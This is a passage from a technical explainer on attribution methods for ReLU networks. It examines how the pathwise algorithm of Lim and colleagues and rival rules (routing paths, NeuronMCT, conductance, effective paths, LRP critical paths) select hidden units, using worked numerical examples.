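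Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, lead to the same conclusion. To compute them, one replaces features with baseline values in every combination and averages the effect of restoring each one. Villani and McBurney show that a feature's Shapley value equals its weight in the region times its distance from the baseline, as long as all the altered inputs stay in that region. At $(1,4)$ with a baseline of zero, the altered inputs leave the region, so the formula wrongly gives $-2$ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The true Shapley values are $-1$ and $+3$, so by this measure $x_2$ is the main reason for the positive prediction.

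This may help explain why Lim and colleagues report better insertion and deletion scores for their path maps than for Saliency and Input×Gradient, the two maps that use every active unit. Insertion and deletion tests add or remove many pixels at once, which can easily take an image out of the region where the full weights apply.

An analyst can also make the role of $x_2$ visible by keeping $h_2$ and showing the two chains separately, with contributions of $(-1,+4)$ through $h_1$ and $(-1,-4)$ through $h_2$. Together with the constants, these contributions still add up to the exact output, and they show that $x_2$ raises the score through $h_1$ and lowers it through $h_2$. The uninformative zero for $x_2$ comes from adding the chains together, not from including the one that lowers the score. A large network has too many chains to show separately, so an analyst has to group them, but grouping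 does not require keeping only the favourable ones.

The favourable path still contains opposing evidence. The weight of $x_1$ in the path through $h_1$ is $-1$, so one of the path's two features counts against the positive class, although the path as a whole supports it.

### How far does a region's formula reach?

A more serious weakness of the full model is that its weights can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. In the worked network, the line $x_1+x_2=4$ separates the region of $(1,4)$ from one in which $h_2$ is inactive. At $(1,3.01)$ and $(1,2.99)$, on either side of this line, the outputs are 3 and 2.99, but the full weights switch from $(-2,0)$ to $(-1,+1)$, and the Input×Gradient map changes from $(-2,0)$ to $(-1,+2.99)$. A ReLU network's output has no jumps because a unit's contribution is zero at the moment it switches on or off, but the weights can still jump.

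How much this matters depends on the number of regions. The table shows how many regions the training data occupied in some of the networks of Chu and colleagues (clothing), Barua and colleagues (health survey and spam) and Sudjianto and colleagues (circles and credit). The training totals for the health survey, spam and credit data are 80% of each dataset, the share that each study used for training.

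| Training data | Hidden units | Training inputs | Occupied regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 8,000 | 23 |
| Ankle boots and bags | 10 | 8,000 | 78 |
| Health survey | 28 | about 203,000 | 1,456 |
| Spam emails | 28 | about 3,700 | 1,981 |
| Two noisy circles | 160 | 1,600 | 530 |
| Credit records | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 |

In the credit network, most training inputs were alone in their region. Barua and colleagues found the same with handwritten digits, where their networks used 9,921 to 9,996 regions, nearly one per image. When a region contains only one input, consistency within it means only that the input has the same explanation as itself. New inputs also often fall in regions that contain no training inputs. In the three-layer spam network, the test emails occupied 507 regions, and 235 of these contained no training email.

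Having many regions would matter little if neighbouring formulas were similar, and sometimes they are. Sudjianto and colleagues tested this by applying the formula of one region to all the data. They measured the AUC, the probability that a formula scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For the circles, the formulas of the five largest regions reached 0.74 to 0.92 within their own regions but only about 0.50 on all the data. In the home lending network, the formulas of the largest regions still reached 0.76 to 0.83 on all the data, so they must have ranked borrowers in much the same way.

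Differences in the weights between regions can also be accurate. To separate an inner circle from an outer one, a network must count a feature in one direction on the left and in the opposite direction on the right, so an explanation with the same weights everywhere would be wrong about the network. The problem is that the weights can also switch where nothing noticeable happens to the output, as at $(1,3)$ in the worked network.

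Barua and colleagues tried to measure how far an input can move before its formula stops applying. In their networks for irises, the median distance to the nearest boundary was 0.145 with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three, where 1 is one standard deviation of a feature. These figures are rough because the method divides each unit's value by the size of its incoming weights. This gives the correct distance in the first hidden layer, but in higher layers it gives a distance in terms of the previous layer's outputs. For $h_3$ at $(1,4)$, the method gives 2.83, although the boundary is 2 away.

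One remedy, used by Sudjianto and colleagues, is to merge neighbouring regions with similar formulas and fit a new regression to the training data in each group. This reduced the home lending network from 62 regions to three and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. For the circles, it lowered the average AUC over 100 runs from 0.917 to 0.872. The new formulas describe the data and no longer reproduce the network's outputs, so merging loses the exactness that was the main reason for using every active unit. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) instead constrains the network's weights to be sparse, which cut the circles network to "10+ non-trivial" linear functions. This preserves exactness but requires training a different network, so it cannot explain one already in use.

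Explaining the output with a path makes the explanation somewhat steadier without retraining, because the formula of a complete path does not depend on the units outside it. The weights of the path through $h_1$ and $h_3$ stay at $(-1,+1)$ on both sides of the line $x_1+x_2=4$. But this helps only if the algorithm selects the same units for different inputs, and a small change in the input can also change the selection.

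## How does the pathwise algorithm choose its units?

Lim and colleagues choose units separately for each input and class. Their algorithm starts at the class scores and works down through the hidden layers. In each layer, it keeps a limited number of units that favour the class being explained, called the target, over the average class.

### One layer at a time

The network first processes the input as usual, so every hidden unit has a value. The pseudocode of Lim and colleagues then repeats the same steps for each hidden layer, beginning with the last:

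1. Compute the gradient of the values in the layer above with respect to the values in this layer. This gives the weights between the two layers, with zeros for this layer's inactive units.
2. Keep only the weights that lead to units already chosen in the layer above, and multiply them by the weights accumulated from there to the class scores. The result, $V_{c,i}$, is the total weight of all chains from unit $i$ to class $c$ that run through chosen units.
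3. Multiply by the unit's value $h_i$ to get its contribution to each class, $C_{c,i}=V_{c,i}h_i$.
4. For each unit, apply softmax across the classes and take the share of the target $t$:

$$s_i=\frac{e^{C_{t,i}}}{\sum_c e^{C_{c,i}}}.$$

5. Take the units with the largest shares, up to a fixed number, and drop any whose share does not exceed a threshold.
6. Keep the accumulated weights of the surviving units and move down a layer.

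In the last hidden layer there are no chosen units above, so the algorithm starts from all the class scores.

The analyst sets three numbers: the maximum number of units per layer (width), the number of layers the algorithm works through (depth), and the threshold on the share ($\alpha$). Lim and colleagues always set $\alpha$ to one divided by the number of classes. The image classifier in their main experiments has ten classes, so $\alpha$ is 0.1, which is the share of a unit that treats all ten classes alike.

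The gradient in step 1 matters because Lim and colleagues record each unit's value before the ReLU. If we multiplied only the value and the weight, an inactive unit with a value of −2 and a weight of −1 to the target would appear to contribute +2. The gradient is zero for an inactive unit, so the unit's contribution is zero.

In the text, Lim and colleagues describe the importance of the last layer's units as $\mathrm{softmax}(W^{(N+1)}h^{(N)})$. Taken literally, this formula adds the units together and gives one number per class. The pseudocode keeps each unit's contribution separate by putting the units' values on the diagonal of a matrix before multiplying.

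In the last hidden layer, the contributions of all the units to a class add up to the class's score minus its output bias. One layer down, the contributions add up to the total from the chosen units above, minus the part that came from those units' biases. The algorithm doesn't rank biases, so no unit in the layers below a bias represents the support it adds.

### The run at (1, 4)

Lim and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on the small example network at the input $(1,4)$, where $h_1=3$, $h_2=1$, $h_3=4$ and $y=3$. They set the depth to 2, the width to 1 and the target to the positive class.

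The last hidden layer has only one unit, $h_3$. Its weight to the output is 1, so it contributes 4, and the algorithm selects it. The first-layer units $h_1$ and $h_2$ feed into $h_3$ with weights of $+1$ and $-1$, so they contribute 3 and $-1$. The algorithm selects $h_1$ and returns the path $\{h_1,h_3\}$.

The network has a single output, so softmax needs a second class. Lim and colleagues assume that a unit contributing $c$ to the positive class contributes $-c$ to the negative class, which gives it a share of $e^c/(e^c+e^{-c})$, but the importances they report do not follow from this formula.

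| Unit | Contribution $c$ | Printed importance | Value of the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | 4 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
| $h_1$ | 3 | 0.953 | 0.9975 |
| $h_2$ | −1 | 0.269 | 0.119 |

The printed numbers equal $e^c/(e^c+1)$, which is the share when the unit contributes nothing to the negative class. Both formulas increase with $c$ and exceed one half exactly when $c$ is positive, so they select the same units for every input and the error does not affect the path.

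A width of 2 would give the same path, because $h_2$ fails the threshold. A depth of 1 would give only $\{h_3\}$, and its map would include $h_2$ again through the lower part of the network.

### What does the threshold guarantee?

The threshold guarantees that every selected unit is active. An inactive unit contributes zero to every class, so its share is exactly $\alpha$, and the rule selects only units whose share is greater than $\alpha$. Excluding inactive units matters because a single one would make the model of the whole path zero. Since an inactive unit's share exactly equals $\alpha$, a programmer has to compare the two numbers at the same precision, because 0.1 in 32-bit arithmetic is slightly larger than 0.1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

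Below the top layer, the same tie excludes any unit with no connection to a chosen unit above it, which keeps the path connected from layer to layer. The tie can't do this for the top layer. With a depth of 1 and a width of 2, the algorithm may return two units that no weight connects. Under Lim and colleagues' definition, these units form a path only if the class scores count as part of it.

A passing unit also contributes more to the target than to the average class. Lim and colleagues describe the selected units in stronger terms, as units that raise the target's score over the scores of other classes and contribute "significantly more" than average. With ten classes, neither description holds in general:

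| Contribution to the target | To one rival | To each of the other eight | Share | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | no |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.100 | no |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.109 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.451 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.208 | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.045 | no |
| −1 | −3 | −3 | 0.451 | yes |

The rule correctly rejects the unit that adds 5 to every score, because that unit doesn't affect which class scores highest. But it accepts a unit that adds only 0.1 to the target's score, and would also accept one that adds 0.001. Only the width therefore keeps weak units out, and only if there are enough strong units to fill the places.

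A unit that adds 2 to the target's score and 3 to a rival's moves the network towards the rival. It still passes, with a share of 0.208, because the eight classes to which it contributes nothing pull the average down. If twenty such units pass in the last hidden layer, the path adds 40 to the target's score and 60 to the rival's, so it supports the rival overall.

How much a rival's contribution can exceed the target's depends on the number of classes. A unit passes only if $K e^{C_t}$ exceeds the sum of $e^{C_c}$ over all $K$ classes. That sum includes the target's term and the rival's, so the excess is always less than $\ln(K-1)$. With two classes the limit is zero, so every selected unit favours the target. With ten classes it is about 2.2, and with the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet benchmark it would be about 6.9. The worked network has two classes, so this problem can't arise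 in it.

The last unit in the table lowers the target's score by 1 but every other score by 3. Selecting it makes sense because the prediction depends only on the differences between scores. However, the attribution map uses only the weights for the target class, so it shows the unit as evidence against the target, even though the unit increases the target's lead over the other classes.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the average class is a poor comparison. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated tests of a method that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022 for explaining why a classifier chose one class over others. The method starts with an attribution map for the target class and subtracts the maps for the other classes, weighting each by its class's share of the probability not assigned to the target. A close runner-up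 therefore counts for much more than a very unlikely class.

For nine classifiers, Eriksson and colleagues changed the pixels of test images by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction each map indicated. Following the plain gradient raised the target class's score, but its probability and the classifier's accuracy did not rise to match. Subtracting the average of the other classes' maps made little difference. The probability and accuracy rose when they subtracted the strongest rival class's map or used the weighted version.

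These experiments concern pixels, so they don't directly test a rule for choosing units. Lim and colleagues' rule is also stricter than a plain average, because the exponentials give the largest contributions more weight. But it treats every class equally, whatever its probability for the image. The rule gives the unit with contributions of 2 and 3 a score of 0.208 regardless of the rival's probability. Wang and Wang's weighting, applied to hidden units, would score that unit at about $2-3=-1$ if the rival were the only serious competitor, and at nearly 2 if the rival had almost no chance.

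### Choosing from the top down

The algorithm is greedy because it makes the best choice in one layer and never revisits it. It evaluates lower units only by what they contribute through the units already chosen, so an early choice can cause it to miss a stronger path.

Suppose the score is the sum of two units in the last hidden layer, with values of 4 and 3. Ten lower units contribute 0.4 each to the first, and a single lower unit contributes all 3 to the second. With a width of 1, the algorithm selects the unit with value 4 and then one of the ten units that feed it. That path contributes 0.4 to the score, whereas the path through the other unit would contribute 3.

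Liu and colleagues measured a similar loss in a small classifier of handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 units and over a billion chains. A search that picked the most important units one layer at a time had to list about 10,000 times as many chains as they were looking for before it included all the strongest ones. A search that picked connections instead of units had to list about 100 times as many.

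They wanted the individual chains with the largest effect in either direction, while Lim and colleagues want a group of favourable units. A large width also makes the greedy order less harmful, because the algorithm no longer depends on a single unit per layer. Still, the result shows that the important units can be very different from those on the important chains, even in a small network.

Judging a unit only through the chosen units can also reverse the sign of its apparent effect. Suppose a lower unit adds 3 to the target's score through one upper unit and subtracts 5 through another. The algorithm rejects the second upper unit because it lowers the target's score. The lower unit then appears to contribute $+3$, so it passes, although its full effect is −2.

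Opposing effects of this kind occur in trained networks. In their digit classifier, Liu and colleagues examined a first-layer unit that was active on 561 of 1,012 validation images of a 3 but on average added almost nothing to the score for "3". The unit has 16,384 chains to that score, and their positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. The pathwise algorithm could rate this unit as strong support for "3" or reject it, depending on which upper units it had chosen.

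Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, instead start from the input and choose one unit per layer, beginning with the first layer. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and repeatedly combines information from them. In each layer, the researchers add the unit that gives the highest joint score with the units already chosen. To compute the joint score of a set of units, they scale the units together from zero to their original values and accumulate the gradients of the output along the way.

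The rest of the network stays in place during this calculation, so an early unit's score includes its effect through every later unit, chosen or not. The drawback is that the researchers must choose a first-layer unit before they know which later units will join it. They require one unit per layer because scoring units individually gave almost opposite results for two transformers with nearly the same structure, with the most influential units concentrated in different layers. The algorithm of Lim and colleagues also chooses separately in each layer, but it may choose no units in a layer.

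### When no unit passes

If no unit in a layer passes the threshold, the algorithm has no chosen units through which to evaluate the next layer down. All contributions there are zero, all shares equal $\alpha$, and no unit passes in that layer or any below it. The pseudocode has no special step for this case, so the algorithm returns only the units it chose in higher layers, if any.

This happens in the worked network at the input $(2,1)$. Both first-layer units are inactive, and the value of $h_3$, which is 2, comes entirely from its bias. The output is 1, so the network predicts the positive class. With the path depth set to 2, the algorithm selects $h_3$ and stops. The map for $\{h_3\}$ is correctly blank, since small changes to the input don't affect the output there.

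An empty path is more troubling when the hidden units do account for the prediction. For example, a network might have three classes and two units in its last hidden layer. One unit contributes 1 to the target, 2 to the first rival and −5 to the second. The other contributes 1 to the target, −5 to the first rival and 2 to the second. Without the output biases, the target scores 2 and each rival scores −3, so the network predicts the target confidently. But each unit contributes more to one of the rivals than to the target, so the target's share from each unit is only 0.27. This is below the threshold of one third, so the algorithm returns an empty path.

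In this example the network reaches its answer by elimination, with each unit ruling out a different rival until only the target remains. A rule that tests units one by one can't detect this. The rule would have to test groups of units or compare the classes after summing the contributions. With two classes the problem can't arise in the last hidden layer, because if the total contribution to the target is larger than the total to its rival, at least one unit must contribute more to the target than to the rival.

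### Width, depth and the units of an image classifier

Lim and colleagues used VGG-16 in their main experiments. Most of its layers are convolutional, so a "unit" could mean a whole channel or one channel at one position in the image. Their method implies that a unit is a single channel at a single position, because they treat a convolution, together with any pooling, as a linear layer that turns one long list of numbers into another, with an entry for every combination of height, width and channel.

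At the usual image size of 224 × 224 pixels, the first hidden layer of VGG-16 has 64 channels but about 3.2 million channel-position pairs. Each pair draws on a 3 × 3 square of pixels, so if the units are pairs, a complete path needs at least 5,625 of them in that layer for its map to cover the image, whereas one channel would be enough.

This fits what Lim and colleagues observed when they varied the settings. Deep paths gave better maps with a large width, which they attribute to the path taking in the whole image. Shallow paths worked well with a small width, because units in the high layers respond to broad areas of the picture. Adding more units to a shallow path made the map worse. They attribute this to the less significant units, which the threshold evidently did not exclude.

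No single width suits every depth, but the algorithm applies the same cap to a layer of 4,096 units and to one with millions. Lim and colleagues offer the settings as a way to generate different explanations of one prediction, but give no rule for deciding which to believe. An analyst who tries several settings and keeps the most sensible-looking map is therefore partly selecting for what people expect to see.

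The method is still practical when it works with individual positions. The full table of weights between the first two hidden layers of VGG-16 would have about $10^{13}$ entries, but the algorithm uses only the accumulated weights from each unit to each class. Ordinary gradient software can compute these with one backward pass per class, so ten classes require ten passes for each layer of the path.

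### Several paths for one picture

A small change to the algorithm produces the separate maps for a fox's eyes and ear. Lim and colleagues first run the step for the last hidden layer as usual to select a set of top units. They then restart from each top unit and choose the lower units for that unit alone. If the first step selects two units, they get two paths for the same class and photograph.

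For a picture of two huskies, the procedure produces one path that highlights the dog on the left and another that highlights the dog on the right. A single map for "husky" would mark both dogs without showing whether the same top unit had responded to each.

Lim and colleagues assume that high-level units represent features such as eyes, ears or separate animals, and they name the features by looking at the maps. The procedure itself doesn't look for these features. Units in the last hidden layer of VGG-16 have no fixed location in the picture because the layer is fully connected, so the match between one unit and one part of the fox is a real observation about that image. Establishing that the unit responds to fox eyes would take more photographs. One could cover the eyes and measure whether the unit's value drops, then cover the ear for comparison.

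The separate maps also may not add up to the map of the joint path. They would if every path used the same lower units, because the path model is a sum over chains and each chain runs through exactly one top unit. However, the algorithm chooses the lower units separately for each top unit. This makes each map cleaner, but the paths can then differ. For example, a lower unit that strengthens the "eyes" unit and weakens the "ear" unit may appear in the "eyes" path but not in the "ear" path, and the joint path may leave it out.

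### Does agreement with the target count as evidence?

The algorithm can take any class as its target, not only the predicted one. Lim and colleagues run it twice on an image of a mantis that their classifier labelled "prison". The run for "prison" highlights the bar-like background, and the other run targets "mantis", the classifier's second choice. They argue that such pairs of maps can pinpoint the causes of a misclassification.

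This flexibility weakens the claim that a path is trustworthy because it agrees with the output. The algorithm keeps only units that favour the target over the average class, so when the analyst chooses the predicted class as the target, the path tends to support the prediction. If the analyst chooses "mantis" instead, the path supports "mantis", even though the network did not predict it.

Lim and colleagues present the path $\{h_1,h_3\}$ as a consistent explanation of the positive prediction at $(1,4)$, in contrast to the mixed evidence from the full model. But with two classes, the rule can only choose units that favour the positive class. The consistency therefore comes from the selection rule, and the path would be just as consistent if the discarded units had nearly made the prediction negative.

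The agreement is not entirely automatic, since the rival-class example shows that a path can support the wrong class. The algorithm also cannot always produce a path for any given class, although Lim and colleagues claim that it can. At $(1,4)$ with the negative class as target, $h_3$ fails the threshold, so the algorithm returns nothing and never reaches $h_2$, even though $h_2$ was active and pushed the output towards the negative class. The algorithm cannot reach the strongest evidence against the prediction because that evidence acts through a unit that, on balance, supports the prediction.

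The rule selects units that favour "prison", but it does not determine whether they respond to the background, the insect or the edge of the frame. The highlighted background is therefore more informative than the path's support for "prison", which is built into the rule. The background gives the analyst a specific hypothesis about the error, and the map for "mantis" helps by showing whether the two classes depend on different parts of the picture.

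Eriksson and colleagues found that ordinary maps are poor at distinguishing between the two most likely classes. They used a VGG-16 classifier of bird species and images where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. The ordinary maps for the top two species looked much alike and differed mainly in intensity, while the weighted maps of Wang and Wang were almost complementary. For one bird, the weighted map for the top species heavily emphasized a few spots in the background, which suggested that the classifier was using something other than the bird.

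They also tested whether the highlighted regions affected the choice between the two species. With the two probabilities scaled to add up to one, the second species started at 0.288 on average. The researchers then kept only the regions marked in its favour and blurred the rest. With an ordinary map from Grad-CAM, which scores broad regions of the picture, its probability rose to 0.461. With the weighted version of the same map, it rose to 0.759, higher than that of the species the classifier had originally preferred. Replacing the unmarked regions with zeros or average colours gave similar results.

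This supports the general idea that comparing classes helps to diagnose errors, but the maps were not built from paths. The pathwise map compares classes only when choosing units. It then shows what raises the target's score, including anything that raises the runner-up's score equally. Two pathwise maps could therefore overlap for the same reason that two ordinary maps do.

The test would be easy to repeat on the mantis. If the background caused the error, replacing it with plain grass should make the network rank "mantis" above "prison", while an equally large change elsewhere in the picture should not. Lim and colleagues report no such test for this photograph, so their explanation involving the prison bars is a plausible hypothesis about one mistake.

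## What other rules select the units?

Lim and colleagues keep a unit only if it favours the target over the average class. Other researchers choose units without comparing classes. Some search for a small part of the network that still gives the same prediction. Others rank units by how much they contribute to the score, or collect the largest contributors until they account for a set share of it. At $(1,4)$ in the worked network, most of these rules select $h_1$ and $h_3$, as the pathwise algorithm does. They disagree more elsewhere, and a search that only has to preserve the prediction can return units that played no part in producing it.

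### Keeping the prediction with few open gates

Wang and colleagues find their routing paths with a procedure called Distillation Guided Routing. It attaches a number, called a gate, to each channel and multiplies the channel's output by it. A gate of 1 leaves the channel unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it. The network's weights stay fixed. For each image, the procedure looks for gates that solve

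$$\min_{\Lambda}\;-\sum_i p_i\log q_i(\Lambda)\;+\;\gamma\sum_k\lVert\lambda_k\rVert_1,\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the full network gives to class $i$, $q_i$ is the probability from the gated network, and $\lambda_k$ holds the gates of layer $k$. The first term is smallest when the two networks give the same probabilities. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up all the gates, so that every open gate has a cost. Wang and colleagues set its weight $\gamma$ to 0.05.

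Gates cannot be negative, because a negative gate would reverse the sign of its channel's output. They may exceed 1, up to a limit of 10, so that the remaining channels can make up for the closed ones.

The search starts with every gate at 1 and takes 30 steps of gradient descent. It returns the gates with the lowest loss among the steps that kept the predicted class. At the start the gated network is the full network, so the first term is at its minimum and only the penalty has an effect. All the gates therefore fall at the same rate at first, and they take different values once the probabilities start to change.

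The number of steps partly determines how many channels survive. With the reported step size of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, a gate whose channel has no effect on the prediction doesn't reach zero until step 29 of 30. After 25 steps it would still be about 0.17.

In the worked network at $(1,4)$, the gated score is $\lambda_3(3\lambda_1-\lambda_2+2)-1$. If the gates must keep the score at exactly 3, their smallest total is about 1.64, with $\lambda_1\approx0.49$, $\lambda_2=0$ and $\lambda_3\approx1.15$. The procedure would close $h_2$, which opposes the positive class, and rescale the other two.

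This procedure kept 13.5% of the channels in VGG-16. In the same paper's supplementary material, Wang, Su and colleagues report 22.43% for AlexNet, an older image classifier, and 12.02% for ResNet-50, where they placed gates only at the outputs of 16 blocks of layers.

The greedy methods used for comparison remove channels 2% at a time, starting with those that have the smallest weights or outputs. On VGG-16 they kept about 89% of the channels. The comparison is a little unfair, because the greedy methods cannot rescale the channels they keep and stop as soon as the predicted class changes.

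*WASD* (2026), a more recent method for language models, similarly searches for the smallest set of jointly active units that maintains a model's decision with at least a required precision. A unit counts as active if it reaches a fixed fraction of its highest value. The method measures these values over altered versions of the prompt, whereas Distillation Guided Routing fits its gates to a single image.

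### Ranking units by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues instead score every unit in the original network and keep the highest scorers. The natural score is the change in output when one removes the unit, but measuring this exactly takes a separate run for each unit. Their first rule, NeuronMCT (for "marginal contribution Taylor"), approximates it by

$$c=\left|\,a\,\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial a}\right|,$$

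where $a$ is the unit's value after the ReLU and $\Phi$ is the score being explained. Ordinary gradient software computes this for all the units at once.

At $(1,4)$, the scores are 4 for $h_3$, 3 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$. These are the absolute values of the pathwise algorithm's contributions. NeuronMCT can therefore keep a unit that strongly opposes the class. The pathwise rule is designed to exclude such units.

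The approximation fails when removing one unit would switch another on or off. At $(4,5)$, $h_3$ is inactive, so NeuronMCT gives both first-layer units a score of zero, even though masking $h_2$ changes the output from −1 to 2.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2019) describes the same weakness for a unit whose effect has levelled off. If a unit of value 2 feeds into a function capped at 1, small changes to the unit don't change the output, so its score is zero even though it produced the whole output. The score can also be too high. If a unit of value 1.01 feeds into $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$, its score is 1.01, but the output is 0.01.

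Khakzar and colleagues' second rule, NeuronIntGrad, reduces this problem by using gradients from more than one point. It scales the hidden values from zero up to their actual size and averages the gradient along the way:

$$c=a\int_0^1\frac{\partial\Phi(\alpha a;x)}{\partial a}\,d\alpha.$$

Khakzar and colleagues use 50 steps for the average. Taken literally, the formula scales one unit at a time, which would give the exact effect of removing that unit. But they also rely on the contributions in a layer adding up to the change in score when the whole layer goes from zero to its actual values. This holds only if all the units in the layer are scaled together.

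Dhamdhere and colleagues propose a third version, called conductance, which instead scales the input from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual picture and adds up the part of the change in score that passes through the unit. The table compares the scores at $(4,5)$, with zero as the baseline.

| Score | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value times gradient (NeuronMCT) | 0 | 0 |
| Exact effect of removing the unit | 0 | −3 |
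| Integrated gradients, whole layer scaled | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Conductance | 0.75 | −2.75 |

All but NeuronMCT identify $h_2$ as the main influence on the score. The contributions in each of the last two rows add up to −2, the change in score from the baseline, but the two rows divide it differently.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object to scaling the hidden layer directly because the result can conflict with the scores for the inputs. Their proof uses functions that pass two inputs through separate hidden units and then multiply them. Suppose one hidden unit holds $x_1$, the other holds $x_2^3$, and the network multiplies the first by the cube root of the second, so the output is $x_1x_2$. When both inputs are 1, integrated gradients on the inputs give each half the credit. Integrated gradients on the hidden layer give three quarters to the first unit and one quarter to the second, although each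 unit depends on only one input. Conductance avoids this conflict but takes more computation.

The choice of rule may matter most in the early layers. Khakzar and colleagues found that the paths from NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad overlapped increasingly towards the end of VGG-16.

Khakzar and colleagues justify ranking all the network's units together by pointing out that each layer's contributions add up to a change in the same output. However, a wide layer divides its total among more units, so a single ranking tends to favour narrow layers. If the totals were equal and evenly spread, a unit in one of VGG-16's 4,096-unit layers would score 784 times as high as a unit in its first hidden layer, which has about 3.2 million units.

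*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies integrated gradients to one layer rather than comparing layers. It keeps the units with the highest scores for the predicted class, generates an image of the features they respond to, and bases an explanation in words on that image.

A ranking of single units cannot show effects that cancel, such as those of the first-layer unit that Liu and colleagues examined in their digit classifier. Conductance cannot show them either, because it sums the contributions of all the chains through a unit.

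### Keeping a set share of the output

A fixed budget of units may be too generous for one image and too small for another. Qiu and colleagues let the number vary. Their effective path starts at the predicted class and works backwards. For each chosen unit, they find the smallest set $K$ of units below it such that

$$\sum_{k\in K}w_k a_k\;\ge\;\theta z,$$

where $z$ is the chosen unit's value before the ReLU, $a_k$ is the output of unit $k$ below it, and $w_k$ is the weight between them. They rank the products $w_ka_k$ and take the largest until the sum is high enough, usually with $\theta=0.5$. The units in these sets become the chosen units of the next layer down. In a convolutional layer, the search covers only the units that feed the chosen one.

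The score at $(1,4)$ is 3, so the units selected below the output have to supply at least 1.5. Unit $h_3$ supplies 4. The value of $h_3$ is also 4, so the units selected below it have to supply at least 2, and $h_1$ supplies 3. In the last step, the rule keeps the connection from $x_2$ to $h_1$, which contributes 4, and drops the one from $x_1$, which contributes −1.

With $\theta=0.8$, the rule has no solution here. It would need 3.2 from the units below $h_3$, but $h_1$ supplies only 3 and $h_2$ is negative. The bias of $h_3$ supplies the rest, but the rule does not count biases. Qiu and colleagues tried values of $\theta$ up to 1, where this problem is more likely.

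The threshold also gives only a weak guarantee across many layers, because it applies to each step separately. In a network without biases, chains made only of kept connections carry at least half the score after one layer, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. For the 16 weight layers of VGG-16, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.0015%, though the actual share may be far higher.

The effective path is faster to compute than a routing path because it doesn't need to train any gates. Qiu and colleagues report that the effective path took 1.4 seconds for AlexNet, compared with 106 seconds for the routing path, and 68 seconds for ResNet-50, compared with 406. Extracting only the top layers reduced the ResNet-50 time to under a second.

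Xie and colleagues apply the threshold to whole layers instead of single units. They measure contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units and finally among the pixels. The output node starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, and each of those adds up what it receives:

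$$R_j=\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j},\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

Here $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the relevance that unit $i$ receives from unit $j$ in the layer above. The relevance in every layer therefore adds up to the score. A positive value counts as evidence for the class and a negative value as evidence against it.

These equations fix the totals but not how each unit divides its relevance. The simplest rule makes each share proportional to the product $w_ka_k$. If biases also receive a share, a unit's relevance in a ReLU network equals its value times its gradient, which is NeuronMCT's score with the sign kept. At $(1,4)$ the relevances would be 4 for $h_3$, 3 for $h_1$ and −1 for $h_2$. The total is therefore 4 for $h_3$ and 2 for $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, rather than 3 for each, because the biases account for the difference. If only the units receive shares, $h_3$ receives 3,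 $h_1$ receives 4.5 and $h_2$ receives −1.5.

The choice of rule can determine whether the scores depend on the trained network at all. Khakzar and colleagues list one variant, LRP-α1β0, among the methods that give the same map for a network with random weights as for the trained one.

To build a critical decision path, Xie and colleagues take the units with the largest positive relevance in each layer until their sum exceeds $\alpha$ times the score. With $\alpha=0.8$, the sum at $(1,4)$ has to exceed 2.4, so the path is again $\{h_1,h_3\}$. With $\alpha=1$, the sum has to exceed the score of 3, but the relevance of $h_3$ is exactly 3, so the definition has no solution. The same happens in any layer without negative relevance, unless the program also accepts a sum equal to the score.

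This rule selects units in each layer independently, so the units it chooses in neighbouring layers may be only weakly related. If all relevances are positive and $\alpha$ is 0.7, the chains that run through chosen units in two given layers carry at least 40% of the score. For three layers, the minimum is 10%. For four or more layers, the rule does not guarantee that any chain runs through chosen units in every layer.

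The reported sizes of these paths look similar for VGG-16, but they count different things:

| Method | What the percentage counts | Images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | channels | average for one image | 13.5% |
| Qiu and colleagues, $\theta=0.5$ | connections | all training images together | 17.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, $\alpha=0.8$, small CIFAR-10 pictures | units per layer | average for one image | 13.3% |
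| Xie and colleagues, $\alpha=0.8$, ten ImageNet classes | units per layer | average for one image | 51.9% |

The last two rows use the same rule and threshold on the same type of network. With $\alpha=1$, the path for the ImageNet classifier contained 98.8% of the units. A threshold that gives a compact path for one classifier can therefore keep almost every unit in another. Xie and colleagues choose $\alpha$ separately for each network by masking units and checking whether the prediction changes.

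### Why is preserving the output not enough?

The objection of Khakzar and colleagues to the early routing paths applies to any method that only tries to preserve the output. They state the general pruning objective as

$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N}\mathcal L\bigl(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(x;m\odot a)\bigr)\quad\text{such that}\quad\lVert m\rVert_0\le\kappa.$$

The mask $m$ has a one for each unit the algorithm keeps and a zero for each unit it removes. The algorithm may keep at most $\kappa$ units, and $\mathcal L$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Distillation Guided Routing replaces the ones and zeros with adjustable gates.

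The objective compares only outputs, so nothing in it excludes units that switch on only because the algorithm removed others.

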